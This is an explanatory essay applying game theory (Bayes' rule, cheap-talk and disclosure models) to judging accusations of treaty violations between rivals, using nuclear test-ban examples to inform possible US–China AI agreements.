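# When to believe a rival's accusation of cheating: game-theoretic models and US–China AI agreements

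## What makes an accusation between rivals hard to believe?

In an arms control agreement, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons or activities. Most agreements also provide for verification, which means checking compliance through methods such as satellite images, compulsory declarations and inspections. No verification system detects every violation, so states that distrust each other often resort to accusations. Other governments then have to decide how much to believe the accuser, which may know more than they do but usually gains if they believe it. Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, have built models of this situation that show fairly precisely when an accusation should change anyone's mind.

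Four actors matter. The accuser, the state that alleges a violation, may simply want the violation stopped, but it may also want sanctions on a rival, an excuse to leave the agreement, or cover for breaking the same rule itself. The accused state wants to be seen as compliant whether or not it is, and it may have secrets unrelated to the treaty that an inspection would expose. The inspectorate checks compliance and reports to the parties to the agreement. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons are not turning nuclear material into bombs. An inspectorate needs access from the accused and often information from the accuser, and it risks losing both if governments think it serves a rival. The other parties to the agreement have to respond to the accusation, usually with little intelligence of their own to compare with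 the accuser's.

Most of the examples come from nuclear arms control, because no verified US–China agreement on AI exists as of December 2026. The two governments have agreed on a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026), but *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still leaves workable verification to further research and testing.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. China has signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had never before directly accused it of breaking its obligations as a signatory. The Chinese foreign ministry called the charge groundless and a pretext for American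 tests. The claim of a pretext had some basis, because a government that wants to resume testing benefits if its rival has already tested. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno recalled that announcement immediately before describing the alleged Chinese tests.

The accusation may still be true. But the United States had a reason to make it whether or not China had tested, so it is weaker evidence for other governments than the same accusation from a state with nothing to gain.

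Dismissing every accusation between rivals would still be a mistake. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, studied violations that are no longer in dispute (NIPP 2021), including Germany's evasion of the Versailles disarmament clauses, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and North Korea's nuclear programme. The accusers in these cases were right, although they were adversaries with their own interests. Adversaries also have the most reason to watch each other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) finds that the IAEA locates suspected secret facilities mainly through information that national intelligence agencies volunteer, and that it has no comparable process of its own. In the early 1990s, Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon by using secret facilities, under an inspection system designed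 around declared ones. Ignoring all accusers with a stake in the outcome would exclude many of the best-informed witnesses, and a state considering cheating could count on their being ignored.

### A bare claim, hard evidence and a tip

An accusation's credibility depends partly on what the accuser offers to support it. An accuser may offer only its word. Game theorists call this cheap talk, a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that cannot itself be checked. DiNanno's speech was close to cheap talk. He gave a date and spoke of yields in the hundreds of tons, but the public had no data to examine.

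Hard evidence is material that others can examine and authenticate, so an accuser cannot show it unless it exists. One example would be a recording from a seismic station that several countries can access. Much of what intelligence agencies hold would not meet this standard. Baker notes that satellite images may be ambiguous and documents from a national agency might be fake. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list among the drawbacks of national intelligence that third parties have difficulty checking it. Better material may also reveal more about sources and methods, meaning the agents, sensors and techniques that produced it.

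Inspectors use a tip to decide where or when to look, not as proof. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty with commentary, cites the case of North Korea, where the IAEA demanded a special inspection of undeclared plutonium production after receiving intelligence. What inspectors find on such a visit can be judged on its own merits, even if the source of the tip is doubtful. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes national intelligence agencies and international inspectorates as complementary, because the agencies are better at finding first leads and the inspectorates have the legitimacy to go to the site and confirm or disprove an allegation. Baker compares this sequence to pooled testing for a disease, where a cheap, error-prone screen picks out the few cases that deserve an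 expensive test.

The American charge became easier to check as officials added details. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the time of the alleged test, 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, and a seismic magnitude of about 2.75, so anyone with seismic instruments could check their records for that minute. Robert Floyd, head of the test-ban treaty's monitoring organisation, had responded to the original speech by saying that the organisation had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). After the time became public, Floyd (2026) reported in a second statement two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, that were far too weak for the network to determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal from the region of China's old test site.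 Liang reports that its wave pattern could fit an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the charge.

The tip therefore had some effect, but it did not settle the question. The treaty's mechanisms for resolving disputed claims, including on-site inspections, will not be available until it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that by October the United States was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

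### How far a charge should move belief

Before hearing a charge, a government gives some probability to a violation. This is the prior. The probability it should hold afterwards is the posterior. The link between them is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the news is if there is a violation than if there is none. Bayes' rule is simplest when one writes it in odds, meaning the probability of a violation divided by the probability of compliance:

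posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether or not the accused cheated, should not change anyone's belief. China's denial was roughly this kind of evidence, since a guilty government and an innocent one would both have issued it. The monitoring network's failure to register a large explosion was not much more informative. DiNanno alleged that China had muffled the test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang cites a 2012 National Academy of Sciences report which found that in rock this reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. The network can reliably identify only explosions above roughly 500 tons, so it would probably have reported no test whether or not China had conducted one.

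The following example will serve for the accusation itself. Its numbers are illustrative. The prior probability of a violation is 10%. The accuser's intelligence raises an alarm in 80% of violations, and also, by mistake, in 5% of cases where the accused is complying. (The IAEA, according to Baker, aims to detect 90 to 95% of diversions of the most sensitive nuclear material, but that is at sites the state has declared.)

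A faithful accuser is a state that accuses only when its own intelligence indicates a violation. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are violations, and its intelligence flags 80 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 compliant cases, so 80 of its 125 accusations are true, or 64%. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 gives the same result, posterior odds of 16 to 9. More than a third of the state's accusations are wrong, although it never lies, because compliant cases are so much more common than violations.

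An opportunist accuser accuses whatever its intelligence says, because accusing pays. Suppose that half of all accusers are opportunists and that outsiders cannot tell which kind they are facing. Then

- the probability of a charge if there is a violation is ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 1 = 0.90;
- the probability of a charge if there is none is ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 1 = 0.525;
- the posterior is (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.525) = 0.09 / 0.5625 = 16%.

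The charge that would have raised the probability from 10% to 64% now raises it to 16%. The sensors and agents behind a faithful accuser's charge are exactly as good as before. Other shares of opportunists give these results, with the rest of the illustrative numbers unchanged:

| Share of opportunists | Likelihood ratio of a charge | Probability of a violation after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 64% |
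| 10% | 5.7 | 39% |
| 25% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

Accusations lose most of their value as evidence while opportunists are still rare. If one accuser in ten is an opportunist, the chance that a violation leads to an accusation rises only from 80% to 82%, but the chance that a compliant state is accused nearly triples, from 5% to 14.5%. Silence keeps more of its value because only faithful accusers ever stay silent. If no accusation comes, the probability of a violation falls to about 2% in every row of the table but the last.

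The table treats the share of opportunists as fixed. In practice, it depends on how other governments respond to accusations, so Bayes' rule alone is not enough. We also need an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies and beliefs where no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. Suppose other governments treated every accusation as 64% likely to be true and punished the accused accordingly. A state that benefits from its rival's punishment would then do better to accuse without waiting for an alarm. That would make the 64% estimate wrong, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

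*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a state that sets its detection system just strict enough to deter its treaty partner from cheating. This is not an equilibrium, because once the partner complies, the inspecting state would be better off never challenging it, which would spare both states the false alarms. A partner who expected this would cheat. The arrangement works only if the inspecting state can commit in advance to making challenges.

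### When to act on a charge

A posterior probability does not tell a government what to do. It can make two errors: ignoring a true accusation, or acting on a false one, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over banned weapons that turned out not to exist. Let *M* be the loss from holding back when there is a violation and *F* the loss from acting when there is none. If the probability of a violation is *p*, acting is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is to say when

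*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold therefore depends on the action. A needless inspection wastes some money, causes some disruption and exposes some secrets. Failing to make a needed one may do far more harm. If it does seven times as much (again an illustrative figure), an inspection is worth making when the probability of cheating is above 1/8, or 12.5%. Leaving the treaty when the accused was complying destroys a working agreement and frees both sides to arm, while a government that stays in for now can still inspect, protest or impose sanctions. If leaving wrongly does four times as much harm as staying wrongly, the threshold for leaving is 4/5, or 80%.

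On these numbers, an accusation from an accuser of unknown type raises the probability of cheating from a prior of 10% to 16%. That is high enough to justify an inspection, which the prior would not have justified, but far too low to justify withdrawal. Even an accusation from a faithful accuser, which raises the probability to 64%, would not justify withdrawal.

Weissenberger's model contains the same two losses. His inspecting state can challenge or accept, and its partner can comply or violate. From best to worst for the inspecting state, the outcomes are accepted compliance, challenged compliance, a challenged violation and an accepted violation. One worked example gives them values of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The inspecting state then loses 0.3 whether it challenges compliance or accepts a violation, so the threshold from the formula above is 50%. If a challenge did nothing to limit the harm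 from a violation, *M* would be zero and only certainty would justify a challenge. He considers challenging every time equivalent to having no treaty.

He also notes that this kind of calculation is limited because it treats the probability of a violation as fixed. That is reasonable if the partner would always comply or always cheat, but a third type of state cheats only when it expects to get away with it. If the partner is likely enough to be that type, the inspecting state should set its threshold to deter cheating, even where the formula gives a different figure.

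For agreements on AI, Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses to ambiguous findings. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspected site or organisation, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases it could demand that the accused switch off computing clusters during the investigation, and the parties could also impose partial penalties. Slight suspicion is enough to justify a request for clarification, which does almost no harm to an innocent state, but a shutdown could be very expensive and so requires much stronger suspicion.

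Accusing a rival in public is itself an action that a state takes only when its confidence passes some threshold. In 1994 testimony quoted by The American Conservative, Thomas Graham Jr., then acting deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a congressional committee that the United States required "a high degree of confidence" before publicly charging another party with a violation. A faithful accuser with a demanding standard of proof would follow that policy, but an opportunist would claim to follow it too.

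## When does a rival's unverifiable claim carry any information?

People often have good reason to act on statements they can't verify, even though an honest accuser and an opportunist can make the same accusation equally easily. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that talk itself doesn't harm the speaker, but a misled listener may respond in a way that does. How much a government can learn from an unverifiable accusation therefore depends on how closely the response it prefers matches the one the accuser wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model that economists still use to analyze this relationship.

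### How bias makes messages vaguer

The model has a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who does not know it but takes the decision that affects them both. Here the sender is an accuser and the receiver is another government. Let *t* be the gravity of a violation, from 0 (trivial) to 1 (as bad as possible), with every value equally likely. The game then runs as follows:

1. The accuser learns *t*.
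2. It sends any message it likes, at no cost.
3. The other government works out which values of *t* would have led the accuser to send that message, and chooses a response *a* on the same scale from 0 to 1.
4. Both receive payoffs that depend on *t* and *a* but not on the message.

The government wants its response *a* to fit the violation *t*, so its payoff is −(*a* − *t*)². The accuser wants a somewhat harsher response, so its payoff is −(*a* − *t* − β)². The bias, β, is the gap between the responses the two would choose if both knew the facts. Sobel's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007) give these payoffs as the leading example of the model.

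An accuser with any bias, however small, will not report *t* truthfully. If the government believed every figure it heard, an accuser that had seen a violation of 0.40 would report 0.40 + β. The government could subtract β from every report, but the accuser would then add β twice. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument rules out only precise messages. If the accuser can choose only among a few broad claims that the government will believe, even the smallest exaggeration may be larger than the accuser wants.

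Suppose there are two messages, "minor" for violations below some cutoff *x* and "serious" for those above it. A government that hears "minor" knows only that *t* lies between 0 and *x*, so it responds at the midpoint, *x*/2. To "serious" it responds at (1 + *x*)/2. An accuser that has seen a violation exactly at the cutoff must find the two responses equally good, or accusers just to one side of it would switch messages. Its ideal response, *x* + β, must therefore lie halfway between them:

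*x* + β = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2β

With a bias β of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the government responds with 0.15 to "minor" and 0.65 to "serious". An accuser that has seen a violation of 0.25 wants a response of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "minor". The cutoff falls as the bias grows and reaches zero when β is 1/4. The accuser then says "serious" whatever it has seen, so the government learns nothing from the accusation.

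The same reasoning works for more messages. Each interval must be 4β wider than the one below it, and the intervals must fit between 0 and 1. Dean (2017) derives a condition in *Cheap Talk* which implies that *N* messages are possible only if β is below 1 / (2*N*(*N* − 1)). This limit is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. The last column of the table shows how much the government's average squared error falls, compared with hearing nothing, when the accuser uses as many messages as its bias allows.

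| Bias β | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Responses | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05, 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.50 | 0% |

Bias makes "serious" a less precise claim than "minor". At a bias of 0.20, "minor" means the violation is in the bottom tenth of the scale, while "serious" means only that it is somewhere in the other nine tenths. Other governments therefore learn much more when an accuser known to want harsh measures calls a violation minor than when it calls one serious.

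Crawford and Sobel prove that, under standard assumptions, every equilibrium divides the scale into intervals in this way. Under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most messages if they chose before the accuser learned the facts, so the accuser's bias hurts the accuser too. But they may not reach that equilibrium, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium as well, in which the accuser talks at random and the government ignores what it says. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction for people who share a language and have no reason to lie, since listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Babbling is a more natural prediction for hostile governments, which often do have reason to lie.

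The model also assumes that the government knows what each response will achieve. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) studies receivers who face many options and understand them poorly. It finds an equilibrium in which the sender gets exactly the outcome it would have chosen itself. An accuser that is also the main expert on remedies may therefore have more influence than the table suggests.

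### Did they cheat or not?

Many accusations concern a yes-or-no question, such as whether China tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. An accuser cannot give a vague answer to such a question, and a single payoff can determine whether the claim carries any information. Farrell and Rabin show this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. In their first example, a high-ability Sally gets a payoff of 2 from a demanding job and 0 from an easy one, while a low-ability Sally gets 0 and 1. Sally tells the employer the truth because she would be worse off in the wrong job. The second example changes one payoff. The demanding job now pays better, so a low-ability Sally gets 2 from it instead of 0. Sally then claims high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

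If an accuser wants sanctions on its rival whether or not the rival cheated, like Sally in the second example, its words can't change what other governments do in any equilibrium. If one of its messages made them more likely to act, it would always send that one, so hearing it would leave their beliefs at the prior. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) considers an even worse sender, one that gains whenever the receiver guesses wrong, and shows that it never fully reveals the truth. The paper's model includes a lie detector that can range from one that goes off at random, which makes statements cheap talk, to a perfect one, which makes a statement as good as proof.

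For an accuser to be honest, something has to make it prefer silence when its rival is complying. The obvious candidate is the treaty itself. Let *G* be what the accuser gains whenever others act against its rival, for example a weaker competitor or cover for its own breach. Let *L* be what it loses when they act against a rival that was complying, because this weakens a treaty it values. If its intelligence were perfect, accusing a compliant rival would bring it *G* − *L* and silence would bring it nothing. It would stay silent if

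*G* < *L*

Real intelligence is imperfect, so the accuser has only a probability *q* that its rival cheated. Let *B* be its benefit from stopping a real violation. If others will act on its word, it does better to accuse when

*G* + *q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

An accuser is honest if this inequality holds after an alarm and fails without one. In the running example, *q* is 64% after an alarm and about 2% without one. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that *G* is 4, *B* is 20 and *L* is 10. Without an alarm, the left side is about 4.5 and the right side about 9.8, so the accuser stays silent. After an alarm, the left side is 16.8 and the right side 3.6, so it accuses. Other governments can believe this accuser even though it gains from its rival's troubles.

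Now suppose a new government that cares little for the treaty takes office, so that *L* falls to 3 while everything else stays the same. Without an alarm, the left side is still about 4.5 but the right side is only 2.9, so the accuser would allege cheating with no evidence. Other governments that understood this would disregard its accusations.

In the running example, the faithful accusers are thus the states that pass the test, and the opportunists are those that fail it. Outsiders rarely know *G* and *L* well enough to be sure which kind of state is making the charge, but they may not need to be sure if the response is mild. With the illustrative numbers, a charge justifies an inspection, for which the threshold was 12.5%, as long as fewer than about 72% of accusers are opportunists. A sanction with a threshold of 50% would be justified only if fewer than about 4% were opportunists.

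*G* and *L* also depend on the response to the accusation. A false accuser gains more from sanctions that cripple a rival than from a request for clarification. *L* would be larger if it included the credibility that an exposed false accuser loses for future accusations.

By this test, the American charge of February 2026 is weak evidence on its own. Washington planned to resume testing, so it stood to gain from the charge and had less to lose if the norm against testing weakened. Someone who believed that the administration privately wanted to preserve the moratorium would judge *G* and *L* differently.

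### Costless messages between adversaries

Theorists of war face a similar problem with threats. In a crisis, a state gains if its opponent overestimates its resolve (its willingness to fight), so irresolute states have reason to make the same threats as resolute ones. Many scholars concluded that diplomacy cannot affect how a crisis ends, as Ramsay (2011) notes in *Cheap talk diplomacy, voluntary negotiations, and variable bargaining power*. Several models with different assumptions avoid this conclusion.

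*Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) shows that when two issues are at stake, a state's choice of which to press can greatly change its opponent's beliefs, even though sending the message is free. A threat over one issue is most convincing when the target seems highly resolved on that issue and does not seem unresolved on the other. Sometimes a state can even make its opponent certain that it will fight unless it gets its way on both. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager 2013), the information comes from the size of the demand. Less resolved states avoid large demands because they fear getting less from the negotiation.

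A third article, *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010), starts from the observation that states arm, mobilise, look for new allies or strike first when they come to see another state as hostile. Making a threat risks provoking these reactions, so a state with little at stake has reason not to make one.

Ramsay assumes that after talking, states can either fight at once or bargain, and that the bargaining has more than one equilibrium. Talk can then coordinate the two sides' actions and change the probability of war. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a buyer and a seller, and crucially assumes that talk affects whether they negotiate seriously at all. A buyer who feigns indifference may get a better price, but there may also be no negotiation, so an eager buyer has some reason to admit being eager.

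*Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* (2017) instead models states that are unsure which policy the other side wants, rather than how much a war would hurt it. Free messages can then be credible and can prevent fighting.

These results show that talk between rivals can carry information. They are of limited help to an accuser, because in each of them the speaker reveals how much it cares, what it wants or whether it will fight, while an accusation is about what another state did. A government that risks a crisis over an alleged violation shows that it is determined, but an opportunist that badly wants its rival punished may be just as determined. The accusation carries information about the violation only if the accuser's willingness to press it depends on whether the accuser believes it.

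An accuser's requests can sometimes show whether it believes its own charge. A state that believes the charge has more reason to want inspectors at the site than one that expects them to find nothing. The American request for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the Geneva speech, particularly since it would open American sites as well. The request would be much weaker evidence if Washington expected China to refuse.

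### Do several accusers help?

The usual way to resolve doubts about an accuser is to look for corroboration. If two faithful accusers with separate intelligence both charge a violation, the likelihood ratios multiply, 16 × 16 = 256, and the probability of a violation rises from 10% to 97%. More accusers are needed when their types are unknown. The next table shows the probability of a violation when every state in a group accuses, again assuming for illustration that half of all accusers are opportunists. "Separate motives" means that whether one state is an opportunist doesn't affect the probability that the others are. "One source" means that either all the states see the same alarm or none of them sees one.

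| States accusing | Separate intelligence, separate motives | One source, separate motives | One source, one motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 62% | 53% | 16% |
| 10 | 96% | 64% | 16% |

Allies that share one source can still corroborate one another up to a point. If ten governments with different interests have all seen the intelligence and all make the accusation, it is very unlikely that all of them are opportunists, so the intelligence almost certainly did contain an alarm. But the alarm may be false, and more accusations based on the same intelligence don't make that less likely. The probability of cheating therefore never rises above 64%, the level a single faithful accuser would have produced. If the allies share a motive as well as a source, ten accusations provide no more evidence than one.

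The table also assumes that each state decides on its own whether to accuse, and that the accused does not adapt to the number of witnesses. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) drops both assumptions. In its model, a potential offender has several opportunities to commit an offence, and a different witness observes each one. Witnesses want to see offences punished, but they risk retaliation if they accuse and the offender escapes conviction. Some also have a private grudge or a private reason to protect the offender. A judge convicts if the offender is likely enough to have committed at least one offence.

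One might expect a severe punishment to deter offences. With two witnesses the reasoning goes differently:

1. If one accusation could lead to conviction, two would make it certain. Facing a severe punishment, the offender would never offend. But then the judge should never convict, which is a contradiction. So conviction requires both witnesses.
2. Since a single accusation is harmless, the offender commits at most one offence.
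3. A witness who has seen an offence infers that the other has probably seen nothing and will not back the charge. Fear of retaliation then makes the witness reluctant to speak.
4. A witness who has seen nothing infers that the other is more likely to have seen something, so a false accusation from spite has a better chance of success.

The witnesses' information is negatively correlated, because an offence seen by one makes an offence seen by the other less likely. True accusations become rarer and false ones more common. In an earlier version, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), the reports become almost uninformative as the punishment grows, and the probability of an offence rises to the level of certainty the judge requires to convict. When witnesses are added, conviction comes to require an accusation from every one of them, and even a unanimous accusation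 is weaker evidence than it would be from a smaller group. With a single witness, by contrast, a severe punishment makes the report highly informative and offences very rare.

Pei and Strulovici's main remedy is to judge each charge separately and convict only if one specific offence is likely enough. The offender then has no reason to ration offences, and the witnesses have no reason to guess what others will say. This can be unfair. Under a 90% standard, someone who is 80% likely to have committed each of two independent offences would go free, despite being 96% likely to be guilty of at least one, while someone 91% likely to have committed a single offence would be convicted.

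A lighter punishment also helps, because one accusation can then be enough to convict. Fewer people offend, although those who do may offend more often. Rewarding a witness who accuses alone would offset the fear of retaliation, but it costs money and encourages collusion. Funding the rewards with fines on witnesses who stayed silent while others accused would give witnesses a new reason to accuse whenever they expect others to.

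States could be in this position if each could see only one part of a rival's activity, the rival could punish a lone accuser through trade, and the penalty for cheating were severe. A violator who knew that everyone was waiting for a second accuser would try to ensure that only one neighbour could see each breach.

The advice to judge charges separately also applies to a single accuser. Suppose, in the running example, that a state of unknown type makes two charges against its rival on unrelated matters. A faithful accuser would make both only if it received both alarms, which happens less than 2% of the time, whereas an opportunist would make both anyway. The second charge therefore lowers the probability of the first violation from 16% to about 11%. This assumes that the violations are independent. If some states cheat habitually, the second charge weakens the first by less and could even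 support it. Either way, adding up many weak charges is a poor way to establish habitual cheating when the accuser may have invented them all.

Allies that share one intelligence source do not have Pei and Strulovici's problem of negative correlation, because none of them has to fear that the others saw something different. But they still face pressure to accuse together. A small ally may fear retaliation if it speaks alone and its protector's displeasure if it stays silent, and either fear will lead it to look at what the others are doing instead of weighing the intelligence. Its support then moves the group towards the right-hand column of the table. An ally's support is more informative if the ally examined the underlying data and not only the accuser's summary, had something to lose by joining, and was free to refuse.

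## What can be inferred from evidence the accuser chose to show?

An accuser that is unlikely to be believed on its word alone can show evidence. Hard evidence can't be made up, but the accuser still chooses which pieces to show. Economists study this choice in disclosure games, where a sender can't lie about the evidence it holds but can withhold some of it.

### Why scepticism ought to force full disclosure

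The classic result comes from two articles about sellers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom's salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal each one but can't misreport it, perhaps because buyers can watch a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by reporting everything.

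An accuser can face the same pressure. As an illustration, suppose it has ten satellite images of a site, taken on different days. Each image independently has a 50% chance of looking suspicious if there is a violation and a 10% chance if there is none. An audience that started with the usual 10% prior and saw all ten would put the probability of a violation at 2.5% if two looked suspicious, 18% if three did, 67% if four did and 95% if five did.

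Suppose the audience knows that there are ten images and assumes that any it has not seen are innocent. If an accuser with four suspicious images showed only three, the audience would put the probability of cheating at 18% instead of 67%, so the accuser shows the fourth. It gains nothing by hiding the six innocent ones. The same is true for any other number of suspicious images, so the audience always learns what the full set contains. Theorists call this unravelling. Senders with the strongest evidence show it, which makes silence look worse for everyone else, so those with the next strongest show theirs, and so on down to the weakest.

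Milgrom's result holds only if disclosing evidence has no downside for the sender and the audience can detect that the sender has withheld something. Usually neither condition holds when the sender is a state with spy satellites.

### Two images out of ten

Suppose the accuser releases two of its ten images, both suspicious. An audience that thinks the accuser took only two will use a likelihood ratio of (0.5 / 0.1)² = 25, which raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 74%.

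But the accuser can show two suspicious images whenever at least two of the ten look suspicious. The chance of that is

- 1 − 0.5¹⁰ − 10 × 0.5¹⁰ = 98.9% if there is a violation;
- 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 26.4% if there is none.

The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 3.75, and the probability of a violation rises to 29%. The images are genuine and the accuser has not lied. If the audience could also see the other eight images and they all looked innocent, the probability would fall to 2.5%, below the prior, because a violating site would produce five suspicious images on average and a compliant one only one.

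The next table shows how the value of the same two images as evidence depends on how many images the accuser took, assuming it shows two suspicious ones whenever it has them.

| Images taken | Likelihood ratio of two suspicious ones | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 74% |
| 3 | 18 | 66% |
| 5 | 10 | 53% |
| 10 | 3.75 | 29% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 50 | 1.03 | 10% |

A state that photographs a site every week for a year can find two suspicious images almost regardless of what happens there. With better surveillance, the accuser knows more about the site, but it also has more evidence to choose from, so others can infer less from a small selection.

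Selected evidence can still be convincing if there is enough of it. An accuser that showed four suspicious images out of ten would raise the probability to 88%, even after fully accounting for selection. Stronger evidence also helps. If a compliant site looked suspicious in only 1% of images, two suspicious ones out of ten would raise the probability to 96%. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) reaches similar conclusions in a more general model. In that model, the sender's best strategy is roughly to make a claim that may be exaggerated, then show data that looks like what would have been produced if the claim were true. The receiver can't verify how much data the sender collected or whether it left any out, but this matters less if the most telling results would rarely occur unless the claim were true.

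Real audiences probably fall between 29% and 74%. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites work suggesting that people allow for selection, but not enough.

The American accusation about 22 June 2020 raises the same issue, because small seismic events are common. A matching signal is fairly strong support if American analysts already had other intelligence pointing to that date, but much weaker support if they searched years of recordings for something that could be a test. The public doesn't know which they did.

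### When silence has an innocent explanation

Unravelling fails if the accuser might have no evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits Dye with a 1985 model in which the sender may have no evidence and can't prove that it has none. A sender with unhelpful evidence can then pretend to have none.

Suppose an opportunist accuser has a 50% chance of having an agent inside the suspected site whose report would establish whether there was a violation. If the agent reports a violation, the accuser shows the report. If the agent reports compliance, the accuser makes the charge anyway and doesn't mention the agent. An audience that knew about the agent would take the missing report as proof of compliance, but one that didn't know whether there was an agent would lower its estimate of the chance of a violation only from 10% to 5%, since the accuser may have no agent.

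An accuser may also keep a damning report secret to avoid exposing the agent who supplied it. If half of the accusers with such a report did this, a missing report would lower the probability only to 8%. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost of disclosure prevents unravelling only if it outweighs the sender's gain from disclosing. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that in the standard models, costs lead senders whose evidence is below some threshold to stay silent, so the audience still sees the best evidence. With intelligence, the best evidence may stay secret, because a report from inside a weapons laboratory is both more convincing than a satellite image and more dangerous to reveal. A weak public case therefore doesn't show that the secret case is weak, but an opportunist with no secret case can make the same argument.

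*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points to a third obstacle, which is that the audience may have only a few possible responses. Suppose a government will impose sanctions if it thinks the probability of a violation exceeds 50%, and otherwise do nothing. If showing four suspicious images is enough to bring sanctions, an accuser with eight gains nothing by showing the rest, and the government won't learn whether the accuser has four or eight.

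### Giving secrets to an inspectorate

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations but hold back to protect sources and methods. International organisations can help if they can receive, analyse and act on the intelligence without letting it spread.

*Secrets in Global Governance*, a 2020 book by Carnegie and Carson, extends the argument to trade, investment and war crimes. One of its examples is from the former Yugoslavia. Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders responded by sending people back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. The war crimes tribunal later developed procedures to protect confidential material, and the United States then gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict senior figures, including Slobodan Milošević.

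As Carnegie and Carson explain in a draft chapter of the book, a state can rarely avoid the problem by publishing its conclusions without the details that would expose a source. Inspectors need those details to check the claim and gather more evidence, and other governments need them to overcome their suspicion of an accuser with a stake in the outcome. Without the details, the accusation is close to cheap talk again. Sharing them only with close allies doesn't help much either, because the accuser often needs votes from governments it doesn't trust with secrets.

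An organisation with a system for keeping secrets can solve both problems. It stores the material securely, lets only a few staff see it, has its experts compare it with other sources, and publishes conclusions without the sensitive details. The system doesn't have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments skilled in cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems, but the protection still kept most others out.

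The 2019 article tests the theory with new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and a study of every nuclear proliferation case it identifies. It finds that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The first finding fits the theory well, but it has other possible explanations. The agency changed its approach to outside information after inspectors discovered the scale of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, just as the Cold War was ending. The discovery gave governments a new reason to share intelligence, and the end of the Cold War made it easier for them to cooperate through the agency. They might have shared more even if the agency had kept the same safes and computers. Comparing the periods before and after the reforms can't fully separate the effect of the reforms from the effects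 of these two events.

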